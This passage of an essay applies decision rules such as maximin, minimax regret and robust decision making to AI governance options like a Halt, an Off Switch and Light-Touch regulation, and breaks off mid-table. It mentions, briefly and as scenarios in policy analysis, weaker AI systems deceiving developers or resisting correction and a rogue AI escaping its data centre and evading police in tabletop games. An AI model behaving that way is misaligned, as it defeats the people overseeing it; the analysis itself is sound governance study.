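The case for maximin is strongest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls later decided that ignorance of the probabilities plays only a minor part, and that what matters is whether the guaranteed minimum is acceptable and the alternatives are not. The article also defends him against Harsanyi. If a person in the gamble above needs 1/*n* to stay alive, taking the guaranteed payment is sensible, even though maximin is usually foolish. It also matters that people choose the basic rules of a society only once, with no later chance to make up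 a loss, and a launch that could kill everyone is similar.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to build a precautionary principle, one of many attempts to make "better safe than sorry" precise. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein 2024) quotes his opening example. Option A will pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, you should choose B. Gardiner recommends maximin where Rawls's conditions hold, but he adds a fourth condition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes as counting only credible threats. He thought climate change qualified, because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions.

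*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that no single rule captures what people mean by precaution and that a few practices from navigation match their intuitions better.

Sunstein accepts much of Gardiner's principle but worries that it applies only to easy cases. People who care little about what they give up should avoid the catastrophe, just as anyone would pay a dollar to remove an unknown risk of disaster. In real disputes, precautions are expensive. A society that followed maximin might spend so much on removing one potential catastrophe of unknown probability that it had nothing left for extremely bad hazards with a 90 percent chance of happening.

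Sunstein also defends maximin against two objections from economists. One is that only a person with infinite risk aversion would follow it. Sunstein answers that this objection presupposes probabilities, which by assumption nobody has. The other, associated with Milton Friedman, is that such ignorance doesn't exist, because people's choices always reveal the odds they have in mind. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds.

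Sunstein's test for using maximin has two parts: how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option ranges from −5 to 10 and another from −6 to 15. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is better. Whether that is wise depends on whether the step from −5 to −6 is trivial or a matter of life and death, and on how much better 15 is than 10. Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but attractive in a few kinds of cases, including some in which nobody can assign probabilities.

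### Does AI governance meet the conditions?

We can easily grant that the probabilities are unreliable and that extinction is an outcome people could hardly accept. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and suggests that nobody has a basis for an answer.

People disagree much more about whether the gains are worth caring about. Sunstein writes that removing the worst cases of AI would mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. The gain above the minimum is almost all that matters to someone who is old or ill and cares only about people alive today, as in Bostrom's 2026 calculation, but someone who counts all future generations can be nearly indifferent to it. So whether this condition holds depends on whose lives count, which is a question of moral philosophy.

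The hardest condition to meet is in Rawls's second feature, which requires a minimum that the person choosing can "be sure of". No governance scenario guarantees an acceptable minimum. Even Barnett and Scher rate the Halt's risk of losing control as Low, not zero. If a secret project succeeded, the Halt would end in the same extinction as a race. Strictly speaking, Gardiner's principle therefore doesn't apply, so it doesn't recommend a Halt.

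Someone who favours a Halt might reply that a well-enforced one is so unlikely to fail that its failure isn't a realistic outcome. Then the Halt has a tolerable worst case and maximin selects it. But an optimist about alignment can likewise say that a misaligned superintelligence isn't realistic, and then Light-Touch might have a tolerable worst case. Deciding which outcomes are realistic requires a rough judgement of probability, as Sunstein notes in a footnote. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson concluded in *The Limits of Precaution* (1997) that anyone who uses maximin has to exclude far-fetched scenarios, and that the line is difficult to draw in a principled way.

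Sunstein's looser standard is more helpful. He thinks strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable, despite the lost gains, if waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that society may take too many precautions as a result. This standard supports serious action on AI but doesn't single out one scenario. It probably fits the Off Switch better than an immediate Halt, since the Off Switch sacrifices few benefits until somebody uses it. Hansson also concluded that precaution must apply symmetrically, so the chance that somebody abuses the Off Switch counts too.

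### Why maximin would favour a party

Harsanyi's example assumes that the person has zero chance of dying soon from anything other than a plane crash. Without that assumption, a car might hit the person in New York, so both jobs have the same worst outcome and maximin no longer favours either of them.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom argued that the risk of extinction can never fall to zero, because some remote physical event could in principle destroy the Earth without warning. Extinction is therefore a possible outcome of every action, and anyone who follows maximin should choose whatever would be best if extinction were coming. Bostrom concluded that, under maximin, everybody should start partying as if there were no tomorrow. He considered this implausible and rejected maximin as a rule for such choices.

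The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a smaller example from Hansson that shows how this happens. A lake seems to be dying, and people can either add iron acetate or do nothing. Some scientists think the treatment will save the lake, some think the lake will recover anyway, and some think it will die whatever anyone does. The lake's death scores −12, and the treatment's side effects on animals score −5.

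| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst outcome of treating the lake is −17, because the treatment would be wasted if the lake were doomed. The worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. Hansson accepts this and calls doing nothing the precautionary choice.

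An attempt to prevent extinction has the same structure. Suppose a Halt fails and a misaligned AI kills everyone. This outcome is slightly worse than the same extinction under Light-Touch, because people would have missed several years of faster growth and better medicine, so maximin favours Light-Touch. If the failed Halt had instead delayed the extinction by ten years, its worst case would probably be the better one, and maximin would favour the Halt. In both cases, maximin ignores how likely each policy is to prevent extinction.

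Bostrom proposed a different rule, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids an existential catastrophe. He counts permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects as such a catastrophe, so a worldwide tyranny that never ends would qualify. Unlike maximin, maxipok distinguishes a policy with a 5 percent chance of extinction from one with a 40 percent chance, but it needs the probabilities that maximin was meant to avoid. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle.

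Maxipok also treats all acceptable futures as equal. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that people can affect the long-term future in many ways besides reducing existential risk, so a policy focused only on survival can be harmful. That focus would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or catastrophic, with little in between, an assumption that Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls "Dichotomy". To see why this matters, suppose one policy gives a 91 percent chance of a future worth 50 and another a 90 percent chance of a future worth 100, with catastrophe worth 0. Maxipok favours the first policy, even though its expected value is 45.5 and the second's is 90.

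### A worked example

An invented example with three possible states of the world, meaning conditions the government doesn't control, makes the rules easier to compare. In the first state, alignment is tractable. In the second, alignment is hard and treaties to stop AI development hold. In the third, alignment is hard and the treaties fail. Outcomes score from 0 for extinction to 100 for the best imaginable future.

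| Option | Alignment tractable | Alignment hard, treaties hold | Alignment hard, treaties fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| US National Project | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Light-Touch | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat of Sabotage | 55 | 20 | 0 |

If alignment is tractable, Light-Touch does best because people get the benefits early and power stays spread out. The Halt scores only 60 because it holds back benefits that would have been safe, and a cheat could gain sole control of an obedient superintelligence. If alignment is hard and the treaties hold, the Halt gives researchers time, while the companies and the National Project build something that kills everyone. Threat of Sabotage slows AI development for a while. If alignment is hard and the treaties fail, everyone dies under every option.

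Every option has a worst value of 0, so maximin ranks them all equally. One way to break the tie is to compare the next-worst outcomes and, if those also tie, the ones after that. Rawls used a similar rule to compare societies, starting with the worst-off person and moving up to the second worst-off. The next-worst value is 60 for the Halt, 20 for Threat of Sabotage, and 0 for the other two, so the Halt ranks first.

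Minimax regret also selects the Halt. An option's regret in a state is the best score available in that state minus the option's own score, and the rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. The best available score is 90 if alignment is tractable, 80 if alignment is hard and the treaties hold, and 0 if alignment is hard and the treaties fail. The Halt's largest regret is 30, which occurs if alignment is tractable. If alignment is hard and the treaties hold, Light-Touch and the National Project each have a regret of 80, and Threat of Sabotage has a regret of 60. If the treaties fail, every option scores 0, so every regret is 0.

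This is why minimax regret avoids Bostrom's party problem. A state in which everyone dies whatever the government does doesn't affect the choice, so the choice depends on the states in which the government can make a difference. In the lake example, minimax regret favours the treatment, because its largest regret is 5 and the largest regret for doing nothing is 7. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chisholm and Clarke preferred minimax regret as a version of precaution for a related reason, that it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

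But minimax regret needs more information than maximin, which requires only a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. To calculate regret, somebody has to say how much better each outcome is, for example that a Halt loses 30 points if alignment is tractable, while Light-Touch loses 80 if alignment is hard and the treaties hold. Someone who agreed with every ranking in the matrix but valued early benefits far more could reach the opposite result.

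Minimax regret can also change its ranking of the existing options when an option nobody chooses is added. Suppose the government considers an all-out sprint to superintelligence. The sprint would score 175 (on a scale extended past 100) if alignment is tractable, because it saves the most lives, and −10 otherwise, because extinction comes sooner. Its largest regret is 90. Adding it raises the Halt's regret if alignment is tractable from 30 to 115, but raises Light-Touch's largest regret only from 80 to 85. Minimax regret now favours Light-Touch, even though the government has rejected the sprint and nothing about the Halt has changed.

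Expected value gives no answer until somebody supplies probabilities. The real contest is between the Halt and Light-Touch, because the Halt dominates Threat of Sabotage and Light-Touch dominates the National Project. If *p*₁ is the probability that alignment is tractable and *p*₂ the probability that it is hard and the treaties hold, the Halt is better when

80 × *p*₂ > 30 × *p*₁.

If treaties have a 10 percent chance of holding when alignment is hard, the Halt is better only if the chance that alignment is tractable is below 21 percent. If treaties have a 30 percent chance, the limit rises to 44 percent. Even if treaties were certain to hold, Light-Touch would be better once the chance of tractable alignment passed 73 percent. The rule that breaks maximin ties and minimax regret both use none of these probabilities, so they would still favour the Halt if treaties had only a one in a million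 chance of holding.

### Changing the worst outcome or the states

Some people think a permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction. Suppose that when a Halt breaks down, a dictator takes control of its inspectors and surveillance systems and never loses power, and that this outcome scores −10. The Halt's worst value is now below 0, so maximin prefers the other three options. Comparing the next-worst outcomes of those three favours Threat of Sabotage. A score of −0.001 would have the same effect, as would any probability of tyranny above zero. Minimax regret still favours the Halt, whose largest regret remains 30.

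A supporter of the Halt can answer that the other scenarios could also end in tyranny, since Barnett and Scher give none of them a Low rating for lock-in. If every option could end in a tyranny scoring −10, they all have the same worst value and tie again under maximin. Maximin rejects the Halt only if we treat tyranny as possible under the Halt but too far-fetched to count under the other options.

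Maximin's choice also depends on how the states are divided. The matrix splits hard alignment into two states and leaves tractable alignment as one. An analyst might reasonably merge the two hard states, because governments can influence whether treaties hold and so shouldn't treat it as part of the background. If the analyst then scores each option by its worst result in the merged state, all four get 0, and the next-worst comparison favours Light-Touch with 90. If the analyst instead uses an average and gives treaties a 10 percent chance of holding, the Halt gets 8, Threat of Sabotage gets 2 and the others get 0. Only because the analyst supplied a probability does maximin then select the Halt without a tie.

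Another analyst might split tractable alignment into two states, depending on whether the Halt's enforcers seize power. If the Halt scores 0 in the state where they do and all other scores stay the same, the Halt and Light-Touch each have two scores of 0, while Threat of Sabotage has one. The next-worst comparison then puts Threat of Sabotage first and the Halt last.

| Change to the matrix | Maximin | Next-worst comparison | Minimax regret |
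|---|---|---|---|
| None | Four-way tie | Halt | Halt |
| A failed Halt ends in tyranny, scored −10 | Tie between the other three | Threat of Sabotage | Halt |
| Hard states merged, scored by the worst result | Four-way tie | Light-Touch | Light-Touch |
| Hard states merged, scored by the average | Halt | Halt | Light-Touch |
| Tractable state split, and the Halt's enforcers may seize power | Four-way tie | Threat of Sabotage | Threat of Sabotage |
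| All-out sprint added as an option | Tie between the original four | Halt | Light-Touch |

The recommendations of maximin and its relatives therefore depend on how analysts rank the worst outcomes and how they divide the world into states. They must make both judgements before applying the rule, and leaving out probabilities makes neither easier. By contrast, dividing a state in two doesn't change an option's expected value, because it divides the state's probability too. The possibility that enforcers seize power would still lower the Halt's expected value, but only in proportion to how likely it is. Analysts who distrust single probabilities can also use ranges, which is less drastic than leaving probabilities out.

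The result also depends on who is choosing. Hansson concluded that local caution may add up to global incaution, and the race to superintelligence could be an example. An American president who thinks only of American interests might decide that the worst outcome is a Chinese superintelligence that the US cannot resist, and that the US therefore has to build one first. A Chinese leader might reason the same way about the US. Each government would then be avoiding its own worst case, but the launch would come sooner and after less safety research.

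## What can be done without trusted probabilities?

Maximin uses no probabilities, while expected value needs one for every outcome. Planners who work on rivers, flood defences and energy often look instead for a plan that works tolerably well across a great many possible futures, or replace each single probability with a range.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. A roulette player faces risk because anyone can work out the odds, whereas an investor in an untried technology faces uncertainty because nobody can work them out.

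In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. If people can win $100 by betting on red or by betting on black, most choose red. If they can win $100 by betting on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow", most choose "black or yellow". No single estimate of the number of black balls explains both choices, because the first makes sense only for someone who expects fewer than 30 and the second only for someone who expects more than 30. People seem to prefer bets whose odds they know, and decision theorists still disagree about whether this is a mistake.

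Deep uncertainty covers disputes about models and values as well as unknown probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has increasingly used the idea in its assessments, according to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024). AI governance has all three problems. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can align a superintelligence before building one, their estimates of the danger range from a few percent to well over half, and Bostrom and Binder give opposite advice because they differ on which people to count.

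Uncertainty also comes in degrees. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe a scale by W. E. Walker and colleagues that runs from uncertainty that statistics can describe to not knowing what we don't know. In between are cases where people can list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, and cases where the science is too weak to support even a good list. Superintelligence probably falls in this middle range.

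### Testing a plan against thousands of futures

Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed Robust Decision Making around the turn of the millennium. Analysts usually agree on a forecast first and then choose the best plan for it. Here they start with the plans and ask in which futures each one would fail. The process has five steps:

1. The people making the decision list their goals, the actions they could take and the facts they can't control. Analysts build a computer model that connects them.
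2. The analysts run every plan through the model thousands of times, with a different combination of the uncertain facts each time.
3. They search the results for a short description of the futures in which a plan fails, such as "rainfall drops by a tenth and demand grows by a fifth".
4. They revise the plans to fix these weaknesses and run the model again.
5. They show the decision-makers what each remaining plan gains and gives up, and let them choose.

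In an early example from 2000, Robalino and Lempert examined whether governments should subsidise low-carbon technology as well as taxing carbon. They compared a tax alone, a subsidy alone, both and neither. Their model simulated many producers who choose between dirtier and cleaner energy and learn from each other's experience. It had 30 uncertain inputs, including the damage from climate change and how quickly clean technology gets cheaper.

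Robalino and Lempert kept only combinations of inputs that reproduced the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use, and ruled out futures in which technology spread faster than it ever had. A search program then picked 1,611 futures that differed from each other as much as possible. Mid-century emissions varied by up to a factor of ten across these futures. They calculated every plan's regret in each future, measured in world economic output.

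The subsidy alone and doing nothing were consistently worse than the other two plans. The tax alone did best if climate damage was small or new technology spread easily, and the combination did best otherwise. The combination was only slightly worse than the tax in the futures where the tax did best, while the tax was much worse than the combination in the others. A computer search of inputs left out of the main analysis found no futures that would overturn this conclusion.

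Robalino and Lempert got this result without estimating how likely severe climate damage was. They used probabilities only at the end, to map which beliefs favour which plan. Someone who thinks that severe damage and slow-spreading technology are both at least moderately likely should choose the combination, so two people can agree on that plan without agreeing on the odds.

Governments have since used the method on real decisions. Lempert and colleagues report that the US Bureau of Reclamation used it with seven states to reduce the risk of water shortages in the Colorado River basin, and that Costa Rica used it to evaluate its national climate plan. But Mogensen and Thorstad point out that these tools are too new for anyone to have observed their long-run results. Existing studies examine how people use the tools and what users think of them, so the case for the method rests mainly on whether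 its reasoning is sound.

### Plans with triggers

The plans that do best in these tests often change as events unfold. An adaptive plan has a first action, signposts to watch, and a prepared response to each. Robalino and Lempert's carbon tax rose by a fixed percentage a year but dropped back to its starting level in a recession. Their subsidy ended once the subsidized technology reached a set market share, or if it had not reached a lower share after a set number of years.

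RAND researchers suggest something similar in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). They divide policies into those that make sense on any timeline and those that depend on a particular one. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Policies in the second group need triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

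Sarma and colleagues advise governments not to attach automatic responses to such triggers, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and people will dispute their significance when they are reached. As evidence, they note that AI systems have already passed milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them. But this record also suggests that automatic responses may be needed. If governments do little after each milestone when they are free to choose, a trigger that only calls for a discussion may achieve nothing. The climate study avoided this problem by assuming that later governments would follow the rules.

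Triggers also depend on somebody seeing the signpost. Drescher (2026), in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, warns that where everyone has a reason to keep information secret, a signpost may become visible only when it is already time to act. Planners would then have to make expensive preparations for many events that never happen. This is a serious problem for AI, because the most important signpost is probably progress inside a few companies. Inspection rights would help, and a government that wants an adaptive plan has to start gathering information long before knowing whether it will need it.

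### Keeping a Halt possible

The Off Switch is an adaptive plan of this kind because governments would build it before deciding whether to use it. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later "option value". This benefit comes from learning something in the meantime that could change the decision.

The scores from the worked maximin example illustrate how large this value might be. If alignment is tractable, Light-Touch scored 90 and a Halt 60. If alignment is hard, Light-Touch scored 0 and a Halt that holds scored 80. Assuming for now that any Halt would hold and that the two states are equally likely, an immediate Halt has an expected value of 70 and Light-Touch 45. Governments could instead build an Off Switch, let development continue, and stop it only if they learn that alignment is hard. If they always learn this in time, they score 90 in one state and 80 in the other,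 for an average of 85, which is 15 points more than halting immediately.

But the warning may come too late. If it comes in time with probability *w*, the Off Switch is worth 45 + 40*w*, which is more than the 70 for an immediate Halt only if *w* is above 62.5 percent. The more likely it is that alignment is hard, the more reliable the warning has to be:

| Chance that alignment is tractable | Chance of a timely warning needed for waiting to beat an immediate Halt |
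|---|---|
| 20% | 91% |
| 40% | 75% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 60% | 44% |
| 75% | none |

A pessimist about alignment should therefore not be content with an unused Off Switch. This fits Barnett and Scher's position, since they also want a Halt. Warnings could come from weaker AI systems that deceive their developers or resist correction. But if the decisive evidence comes only from a superintelligence, *w* is close to zero and an unused Off Switch has little value. It may also lose value as chip controls become less effective.

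The inspectors, chip registers and shutdown powers that the Off Switch would use to stop a rogue project could also help a government shut down its competitors or critics. Suppose such abuse would be as bad as extinction and so scores 0. With a 50 percent chance that alignment is hard and an 80 percent chance of a timely warning, the Off Switch is worth 77 points and Light-Touch 45, so the Off Switch is worth building unless the chance of abuse is above about 42 percent. With only a 5 percent chance that alignment is hard, the scores are 88.7 and 85.5, and a 4 percent chance of abuse is enough to make the Off Switch worse than Light-Touch. People who disagree about how likely alignment is to be hard will therefore disagree about how much risk of abuse to accept, even if they agree on how likely abuse is. The risk of abuse is a weaker reason to prefer an immediate Halt to the Off Switch, because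 a Halt would need the same inspectors and powers.

Rivals might also react before anyone uses the Off Switch. If the US alone built the means to find and disable AI projects around the world, China could reasonably suspect that the US meant to stop Chinese projects and continue its own. China might then hide chips or speed up its projects. An Off Switch built jointly by many countries would be less threatening but would take longer to negotiate.

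Planners can try to keep options open without preparing to stop AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the US prioritise avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course that takes, and keep as many long-term options as possible. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to restrict the pace of progress. Someone who expects a fast race to cause extinction would say that it gives up the only option that matters, being able to stop AI.

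### Using a range of probabilities

Many people can't give an exact probability but can give a range. Someone might say that the chance that alignment is tractable is between 20 and 60 percent, and that choosing any single figure in that range would be arbitrary. Philosophers call such ranges imprecise probabilities. Under a cautious rule for using them, one option is better than another only if its expected value is higher at every probability in the range.

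The table below applies this to the choice between a Halt and Light-Touch. It uses the same scores and a 30 percent chance that treaties hold when alignment is hard, so the break-even probability of tractable alignment is still 44 percent.

| Range for the chance that alignment is tractable | Expected value of the Halt | Expected value of Light-Touch | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–30% | 28–35 | 9–27 | Halt |
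| 20–60% | 31–46 | 18–54 | neither |
| 50–80% | 42–53 | 45–72 | Light-Touch |

In the bottom row the two sets of values overlap, but Light-Touch is still better because it scores higher at every probability. In the middle row, the Halt scores higher at the low end of the probability range and Light-Touch at the high end, so the options are incomparable rather than equally good. If they were equal, a small improvement to one would make it the better choice, but adding a point to every Light-Touch score still leaves the middle row undecided.

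The chance that treaties hold is also uncertain. If it is between 10 and 30 percent, the break-even probability of tractable alignment ranges from 21 to 44 percent. The Halt is then clearly better only for people whose whole range for tractable alignment is below 21 percent, and Light-Touch only for those whose whole range is above 44 percent. For everyone else, neither option is clearly better.

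The philosopher John Broome would avoid this result by keeping expected value. His advice on climate policy is to "do your best with probabilities and values", even if the probabilities are only a best guess. For Mogensen and Thorstad, the intuitive problem is that the best policy on one guess could be catastrophic on another that the evidence doesn't rule out. Broome's approach does always give an answer, which is an advantage because a government has to do something.

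Other rules can be used to choose between incomparable options, but they give different answers. One compares the lowest expected value of each option, which in the middle row favours the Halt by 31 to 18. Another takes a weighted average of each option's lowest and highest expected values, and favours Light-Touch if the highest gets more than about 61 percent of the weight. A more permissive rule allows any option that is best at some probability in the range, so here it allows both. Mogensen and Thorstad object that the first two rules depend only on the extremes and ignore how a policy does under moderate assumptions. They also object that the permissive rule lets a single probability justify a choice, however badly that choice does at all the others.

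An undecided comparison can still show a government what it would need to learn. In the middle row, evidence that lowered the upper limit from 60 to 40 percent would settle the choice, but raising the lower limit from 20 to 30 percent would leave it undecided.

### Two objections to "good enough in most futures"

Researchers who use Robust Decision Making often recommend robust satisficing. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, describe this rule as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances. They propose it as a replacement for maximising expected utility when uncertainty is severe. Mogensen and Thorstad raise two objections.

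The first is that the rule may implicitly bring probabilities back in. To say that one option succeeds in a "wider" set of futures, an analyst has to measure the set, and any measurement gives some futures more weight than others. Martin Starr, whose work in the 1960s inspired some of the RAND researchers, openly treated all possible assignments of probabilities as equally likely. Rosenhead and colleagues, who wrote a classic 1972 paper on robustness, acknowledged that their measure was equivalent to treating all outcomes as equally likely and scoring each one as acceptable or not.

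In the middle row of the table, the Halt is better when the chance of tractable alignment is between 20 and 44 percent. That is 61 percent of the range, so the Halt seems more robust than Light-Touch. But an analyst could equally well measure the range in odds, meaning the chance of tractable alignment divided by the chance of hard alignment. The range then runs from 0.25 to 1.5, with the break-even point at 0.8. The Halt is better in only 44 percent of that range, so Light-Touch seems more robust even though the facts are the same.

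Choosing which futures to include raises the same problem. Robalino and Lempert could discard futures that didn't fit fifty years of data. Nobody has such data on superintelligence, so an analyst who leaves out sudden jumps in AI capability, or secret projects that evade inspection, in effect gives them a probability of zero.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the objection may be answerable. One possible reply is that judging a future plausible requires much less than giving it a probability, and people who disagree widely about the odds can often agree on which futures are plausible. Another is that analysts don't have to count futures at all. Lempert and his colleagues write that their method "does not determine the best strategy" and only reduces a complicated problem to a few important trade-offs. This avoids the hidden probabilities but doesn't rank the strategies.

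A practical test is whether the result holds under different ways of counting. The result for the combined climate policy probably does, because that policy did best over a larger part of the map and lost little elsewhere. The choice between a Halt and Light-Touch depends on how one counts, at least on the scores used here.

The second objection is that robustness doesn't require satisficing, so satisficing needs another justification. Starr's rule was to choose the option that is best under the largest number of probability assignments, which is robust but doesn't involve accepting an option just because it is good enough.

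Mogensen and Thorstad reply with a comparison to voting. Treat each future as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each votes only for its favourite option. Under satisficing, each approves every option it finds acceptable, as in approval voting. Suppose there are 100 futures:

| Option | Futures in which it is best | Futures in which it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | 40 | 40 |
| Halt | 35 | 55 |
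| Verified slowdown | 25 | 85 |

Counting how often each option is best selects Light-Touch, although it is unacceptable in 60 futures. Counting how often each option is acceptable selects the slowdown, which is seldom the best but usually acceptable. The first method also depends on how finely analysts divide the options. If they split Light-Touch into two almost identical versions that are each best in 20 futures, the Halt comes first. The split doesn't change how often the other options are acceptable.

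The comparison is a good reason to prefer satisficing to counting first places, but somebody still has to define "acceptable". Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance from the RAND researchers on how small a regret must be to be acceptable, and assume that decision-makers set the limit. In the table above, a stricter standard could easily cut the slowdown's 85 approvals to 30. The rule also treats all failures alike, so a future with disappointing growth counts against an option as much as one in which everyone dies. For AI, planners could reduce this problem by defining "acceptable" as avoiding an existential catastrophe. The rule would then resemble Bostrom's maxipok, but would count futures instead of using a probability.

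### Has anyone done this for AI?

For several years, people on online forums have proposed applying these methods to AI governance, but supporters of the idea have acknowledged that nobody had done it. In June 2026, Drescher was still "not aware of anyone doing this for AI governance". Drescher proposes open-source software that would generate tens of thousands of scenarios, and perhaps a consultancy to adapt it for individual think tanks. Drescher argues that ordinary scenario planning can't cover enough possibilities. In a crisis over Taiwan alone, China might blockade or invade the island, the chip factories might or might not survive, and the US might or might not have stockpiled chips.

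Drescher also warns that if many think tanks used versions of the same model, they would all make the same mistakes, and that AI companies could use the software to predict what safety advocates would do next. But Drescher expects no major hurdles in applying a tested method to a new field, which seems too optimistic. A model for AI would have to connect actions such as chip monitoring and licensing to extinction, war and tyranny, through uncertain facts such as the number of secret projects and the speed at which AI automates research. Climate modellers can check at least part of their work against history, which would probably be harder for AI. Clarke and colleagues' causal map of 26 features is a possible starting point, but somebody would still have to supply believable ranges for all of them.

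Studies from 2025 and 2026 have covered parts of this work. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) probably comes closest to running many cases by computer. It uses a language model to simulate a panel of five judges and rate scenarios for severity, magnitude and plausibility. But it covers the harm that AI-generated media could do to American news by 2029, so it doesn't help to choose between a Halt and a National Project. It also relies on a language model's ratings, whereas the climate study used a model checked against economic data.

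RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 participants, including senior officials, worked through a scenario where a virus that AI had helped to create was accidentally released. Such exercises can expose gaps in a government's preparations, but ten sessions on one scenario can't show how a policy would perform across thousands of scenarios.

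Other researchers have adopted the principles without the computation. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that because regulators face deep uncertainty, they need to be able to act early, scale up their response and change it quickly. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites RAND's method and a British study that used it to evaluate state support for nuclear power. Leading AI companies already use a kind of trigger, since their safety frameworks require stronger protections once a model shows certain dangerous capabilities. But each company writes its own framework, so these are not a national or global plan.

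Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that advice based on predictions can undermine trust and lead to bad decisions when the world is changing fast. Some AI risk researchers have not given up on prediction, however. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls comprehensive modelling of AI risk "still in its infancy" and notes that researchers often build scenarios and estimate probabilities separately. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes combining the two. One team would regularly write detailed catastrophe scenarios, insurance and risk analysts would estimate the probability and cost of each, and the two groups would learn from each other. In its mathematical model, this gives better estimates than relying on past events alone, under reasonable assumptions about costs. Insurers can correct their estimates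 for car bombs or pandemics as events occur, but they could not do this for human extinction.

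## What if the chosen arrangement breaks down?

The calculations so far mostly end when governments put a plan in place, but the plan then has to survive elections, wars, accidents and cheating, possibly for decades. Regime breakdown is the failure of an arrangement after it is in place, through cheating, withdrawal, collapse or abuse. It can happen in any of Barnett and Scher's four scenarios, and it may leave the world in more danger than if nobody had tried to set up the arrangement.

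### How each arrangement fails

A government can sign up to a Halt and then hide a project. In 1975 the Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, one of Barnett and Scher's precedents for a Halt, yet it ran a huge secret biological weapons programme that Russia admitted only in 1992. A government can also leave openly. Even if everyone complies, better algorithms may shrink the number of chips a dangerous project needs until inspectors can no longer find such projects. A Halt could also last but become harmful if the people who run the inspections use them to stay in power.

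A National Project fails if it loses its lead or if somebody seizes it. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated American AI companies, and he thinks much of China's progress comes from copying American work. If he is right, the American lead is shorter than the project's leaders may believe, and they might find this out only after using the time they had meant for safety to move faster.

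Light regulation is likely to fail when events move faster than governments respond. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Most begin a few months before AI automates AI research, with no international deal. The players usually race, and by the end the AI systems could easily take over if they were misaligned (the person playing them decides whether they are). Often the presidents let the race continue and reverse course after a shock, such as an AI escaping from its data centre, when it is usually too late.

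In three or four games, an international agreement had shut down most data centres, the US or China was running a small secret project on smuggled chips, and a rogue AI was moving from computer to computer to avoid the police. This is weak evidence of how real officials would act, because people who already worry about superintelligence designed the game. But it suggests that a government may attempt a Halt after years of Light-Touch, when a Halt is hardest to enforce.

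Threat of Sabotage fails if nobody believes the threats, or if somebody carries one out and the victim retaliates.

### Counting the cost of a collapse

Small yearly risks add up, as the earlier example of 1 percent a year reaching 63 percent over a century showed. The same arithmetic applies to a treaty. Suppose, as an invented example, that governments plan a 20-year Halt with a 3 percent chance of collapse each year. The chance that it lasts is 0.97²⁰, or 54 percent, so it breaks down with a probability of 46 percent. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent after a collapse, because the race resumes with better chips and less trust, and 5 percent after an orderly finish. The total risk is then

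0.46 × 40 + 0.54 × 5 ≈ 21 percent.

If the risk without a Halt is 30 percent, the Halt is worth having even though it fails almost half the time. It is worse than no Halt only if the chance of breakdown over the 20 years is above 71 percent, or about 6 percent a year.

That limit depends on how high the risk is after a collapse. If it were 60 percent, the Halt would be worse than no Halt at any yearly chance of collapse above about 3 percent. If a collapse only returned the risk to the original 30 percent, the Halt could never be worse than no Halt, however likely it was to collapse.

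The length of the Halt can also change. Suppose the risk from an orderly finish starts at 30 percent and falls by about 8.6 percent of its value each year, so that it reaches 5 percent after 20 years. A longer Halt then makes the finish safer but gives the agreement more time to collapse.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance that a 20-year Halt breaks down | Total risk with a 20-year Halt | Best length | Total risk at the best length |
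|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4% | 6% | 39 years | 4% |
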